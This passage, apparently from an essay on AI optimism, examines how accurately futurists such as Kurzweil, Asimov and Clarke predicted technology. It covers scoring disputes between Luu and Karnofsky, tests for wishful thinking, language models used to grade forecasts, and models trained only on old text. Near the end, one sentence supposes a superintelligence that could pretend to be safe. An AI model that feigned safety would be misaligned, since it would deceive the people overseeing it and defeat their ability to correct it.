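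Part of the disagreement is about vague predictions. Luu refused to score predictions that something "may" happen, because no event could prove them wrong, and he required other predictions to be true as written. Arb was more generous and gave Asimov full marks for saying that computers "may well" be used to encourage human creativity, and even for a series of questions about how computers might affect professional sport. Luu also thought near misses should count as wrong, while Karnofsky left them out.

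Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about how to combine the volunteers' ratings of Kurzweil's statements. Karnofsky counted every rating individually. Luu preferred to average the ratings for each statement and then count how many came out as true. A reply to Luu on LessWrong tried several methods on the same 2019 data, after removing nine volunteers who had skipped many statements.

| Way of counting | Result |
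|---|---:|
| All ratings that were "true" or "weakly true" | 24% |
| All ratings that were "true" | 12% |
| Statements for which "true" was the most common rating | 14 of 105 (13%) |
| Statements with an average rating better than "weakly true" | 8 of 105 (8%) |
| Statements for which the middle rating was "true" | 6 of 105 (6%) |
| Statements with an average rating closer to "true" than to "weakly true" | 3 of 105 (3%) |

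The reply argued that the strictest method gives too much power to a few volunteers who misread a statement or have their facts wrong. It also objected to treating everything short of "true" as false. If something happens in 2011, a forecaster who said in 1960 that it would happen by 2010 made a much smaller mistake than one who predicted it for 1965.

These are fair objections, but Kurzweil's record is still poor. The reply's writer checked the 14 statements that volunteers most often called true and agreed with only eight, of which five or six seemed non-trivial. Eight out of 105 is close to Luu's 7 per cent, even though Luu used a different list of predictions.

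Neither Luu nor Karnofsky had a proper baseline. Getting 45 of Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations right was impressive if well-informed people in 1967 would have given each a 20 per cent chance, but poor if they would have given each 60 per cent. Karnofsky mentions two other studies, with accuracy rates of 76 and 37 per cent, and says he can't interpret them without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Fye and colleagues reported in 2013 that long-term technology forecasts did worse than a random guess, but that comparison depends on the kind of guess. A coin toss on whether an invention will appear by 2050 has a fair chance of being right, while a guess that picks one year of the century at random will nearly always be wrong.

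The two men were also answering different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether we should ignore long-range forecasts altogether, and even a one-in-three success rate on difficult questions would be a reason not to. Luu, who wanted to know whose methods to trust, found that the more accurate forecasters knew their subjects in depth and examined their own mistakes, while the futurists tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. He also thought Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly the boring ones.

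Luu's gloomier conclusion is more relevant to early optimism than Karnofsky's, because an early optimist needed to trust a whole vision of the future, with many bold parts. Karnofsky is still right that the record doesn't make forecasting hopeless.

### What the scores leave out

Even a perfect score in these studies would not have justified early optimism, because they mostly cover forecasts of whether a technology would exist or how people would use it, not whether it would make the long-run future good. A futurist's excellent record is a reason to believe that advanced AI will arrive when they predict, but its arrival alone doesn't make a good future more likely than extinction.

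Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture, so its data offer a clue about how well people foresee the effects of technology. Karnofsky gives figures for all predictions and for those about technical capabilities, and subtracting the second set from the first gives the figures for the remaining predictions.

| Writer | Right about technical capabilities | Right about economic and cultural effects |
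|---|---:|---:|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Together | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers were worse at predicting technology's effects than its capabilities. Their predictions about effects may have been harder or bolder, so this doesn't prove that effects are harder to foresee. But it is a reason to be cautious when someone with a good record of predictions about computers makes a confident forecast about human welfare.

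Heinlein predicted that humanity would not die out by 2000, and Arb could mark him right. If he had correctly predicted extinction, nobody would have been left to score him. No collection of old forecasts can therefore show how good people are at predicting extinction. Old texts can still show whether the optimists judged fairly and what reasons they had.

### Comparing welcome and unwelcome predictions

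If wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely, their predictions of outcomes they want should come true less often than their predictions of outcomes they dread. In Mayraz's model, with the same numbers as before, a futurist who predicts every event that seems more likely than not will predict a welcome event when its probability on the evidence is as low as 27 per cent, but an unwelcome one only when that probability is at least 73 per cent.

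Among Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, the two that volunteers rated most accurate were that society would still have an underclass and that privacy would still be a political problem. Five others, all about convincing virtual contact with other people, were rejected by every volunteer who judged them. Predicting that an old problem will continue is easier than predicting that someone will invent a new machine, so a fair test has to compare predictions of equal difficulty.

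The next table uses invented numbers for two imaginary writers.

| Writer | Type of prediction | Welcome predictions that came true | Unwelcome predictions that came true |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Follows a trend | 14 of 20 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| A | Bold | 16 of 80 (20%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| A | All | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| B | Follows a trend | 10 of 20 (50%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
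| B | Bold | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| B | All | 26 of 100 (26%) | 32 of 50 (64%) |

B was less accurate about good news than bad at both levels of difficulty, as wishful thinking would produce. A's totals show the same pattern, but only because most of A's welcome predictions were bold and so harder to get right. At each level of difficulty, A was equally accurate about good and bad news.

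The researchers would have to decide what each author welcomed, since Moravec liked the prospect of machines replacing people. The people rating difficulty should not know whether a prediction came true, because successful predictions tend to look obvious afterwards.

They would also need about 90 predictions of each kind, at the same level of difficulty, to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between 50 and 70 per cent accuracy. Arb could mark 277 of Clarke's predictions right or wrong, which might be enough, but only 52 of Asimov's.

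A clear gap would be better evidence of wishful thinking about outcomes than the test of the Maes–Garreau law, which covered only dates. It still would not be conclusive. People work to bring about what they want and prevent what they fear, so some welcome predictions come true because of that effort, and some warnings fail because people listened. Both effects would tend to hide wishful thinking. An author could also be fair about low-stakes technologies such as flying cars but unable to think clearly about extinction.

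The same test would work on pessimists. If fear drives their predictions, the unwelcome ones should fail more often. Luu looked briefly at some well-known pessimists, including Paul Ehrlich, and found them no more accurate than the optimists. But the records of a few famous people can't show much, just as the bet between Simon and Ehrlich couldn't settle their dispute.

### Letting language models do the scoring

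Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, which is one reason so few people have scored old predictions. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried to speed up the work for Sage, a forecasting organisation. He gave a newspaper article by Asimov to two OpenAI language models and asked them to find the predictions and score them by rules similar to Arb's.

Arb had found 14 predictions in the article. In the run that Spicer reports, the model found ten of them and gave seven of the ten the same score as Arb. It missed two about birth rates, perhaps because it didn't classify them as predictions about technology, and two about space, which it may have combined with others. The two models' counts for the same article also varied, from 6 to 17 for GPT-4o and from 12 to 17 for o1.

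One article is a very small test, and both models are now old. Newer models might agree with Arb more often, but Arb's scores are not a reliable standard, as the argument over Heinlein's aircraft shows. A more useful test would have several people and several models score the same predictions, with every score published alongside a reason. Readers could then see how much the result depends on how strictly the predictions are read.

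Spicer didn't ask the models to rate difficulty, a task he expected to be harder. A current model's training data includes text about smartphones, so it may rate Asimov's telephone screens as less surprising than a reader in 1964 would have.

### Looking for reasons in old texts

Hit rates can't show why someone believed a prediction. A reader of Karnofsky's essay suggested going back to the arguments of futurists and sceptics to see whether each side had good reasons at the time. The futurists might have ignored serious objections, or the sceptics might have dismissed a good argument without reading it.

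Researchers could do this systematically for early optimism. They would collect every passage that predicts a good long-run future from a fixed set of books, magazines and mailing-list archives, and choose the sources before reading them. For each passage, they would record:

- whether the author gave a reason
- whether the reason concerned the arrival of the technology or its effects
- whether the prediction depended on a condition, and whether the author said how likely people were to meet it
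- whether the author mentioned evidence on the other side

Two people should code each passage separately. If they agree on 85 per cent of the passages, that may sound high, but some of the agreement could be chance. Suppose each of them marks 70 per cent of passages as giving a reason. They would agree by chance 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

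(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.64

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A result of 0.64 is respectable, but it would leave a fair number of passages for a third person to decide.

A study like this could show whether reasons to expect good outcomes rather than bad ones were common in print, and whether ordinary enthusiasts gave them less often than the well-known authors. If nearly all the reasons were about faster computers, the charge that optimists used hope to fill a gap in their argument would look much stronger. But people don't always write down their reasons, especially in short messages to friends who already agree, and they sometimes write down good reasons that they found only after making up their minds.

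To find out whether a reason mattered to its author, we need to see what happened when it failed. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. The real rise was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, about 18 years later than he first predicted, and kept the rest of the forecast. Ehrlich also moved his date when the famines he had predicted for the 1970s did not come on the scale he expected, changing the text of his book to say "1970s and 1980s".

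A proper study would need many more cases, including people who changed their minds. Those people may be hard to find, because someone who stops believing in a glorious future may stop writing about it. The researchers would also have to check whether each author had other reasons for the belief. Such a study would come closest to the last of the four tests, whether the belief would have changed if its grounds had failed. It would work only for authors who wrote about the same subject for many years.

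### Language models that know only the past

Everyone who reads old forecasts today knows what happened next, so a language model trained only on text from before a certain date might help show what people could have concluded at the time.

Telling a modern model to ignore the last twenty years may not work. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) describes one way to check. The researcher tells the model to use nothing after, say, 2005 and asks for a forecast one year ahead, then repeats the request with a different pretended date and the same 2005 limit. If the model is following the instruction, the two forecasts should be the same, because the permitted information has not changed. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes another check. The researcher first gives the model only a name and a date and measures how strongly it recalls the result. If its forecasts are most accurate where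 its recall is strongest, it is probably remembering instead of predicting.

The more direct solution is to build a model from old text alone. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Language Model from 1913*, using English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. They removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions, then trained a model called TypewriterLM on the rest.

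Teaching the model to answer questions was also risky, because developers usually do this with examples written by modern people or modern AIs. Luo and colleagues built the answers from old documents, using only words from the source passage and a short list of common words such as "the". However, they used a modern model to write some of the questions, which people then checked.

To see whether the cutoff had worked, they measured how much 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 surprised the model. The measure is:

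surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives to the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

TypewriterLM assigned lower probabilities to events after 1913 than to earlier ones, while a modern model assigned about the same probabilities to events from every period. But later information easily gets into such models. One from a similar project was meant to contain no information from after 1930, yet it correctly named the American president of 1936.

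A model trained only on text up to 1913 is little use for questions about nanotechnology, but models with later cutoffs exist. Luo and colleagues mention families with one model for each yearly cutoff from 2000 to 2024. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes another family, but its cutoffs start in 2013, which is slightly too late. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built models that people can question in ordinary conversation, described in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*. These projects mostly aim to test financial forecasts with models that weren't trained on later prices.

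A researcher could take a language model trained on text up to 2005 and give it two sentences that differ only in whether advanced machines leave humanity better or worse off. The researcher would then compare the sentences' surprisal, which is higher for less probable text. If the gloomy sentence's total surprisal were two bits higher, the model would be assigning it a quarter of the cheerful sentence's probability. The researcher should try many wordings, because some phrases are rare for reasons unrelated to the future.

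A model trained on text available in 2005 would learn people's hopes along with their evidence. If transhumanists filled that text with optimistic predictions, the model's forecasts would probably be optimistic too, which would show that optimism was common but not that it was justified. Removing the optimists' own writings from the training text and repeating the test would help a little, but novels, advertisements and company reports have biases of their own.

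These models are also weak. On a set of fairly easy multiple-choice science questions, TypewriterLM got 43 per cent right, while a smaller modern model got 77 per cent. He and his colleagues describe their models' accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what was predictable. If such a model doesn't produce the idea that a superintelligence could pretend to be safe, a thoughtful person in 2005 might still have been able to think of it. If the model does produce the idea, and no text from later years leaked into its training data, then the idea was available at the time.

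A more modest and seemingly more promising use of a model is to estimate how surprising each prediction was at the time. If its training data ended just before the forecaster wrote, its estimates could supply the baseline that Albright, Arb and Luu all lacked. Researchers could first test those estimates on questions with known answers. If events that were assigned a 20 per cent chance of happening by 2010, using a model trained on data up to 2000, happened about 20 per cent of the time, researchers could use the model's estimates to judge whether Kurzweil's successful predictions were surprising or obvious when he made them.
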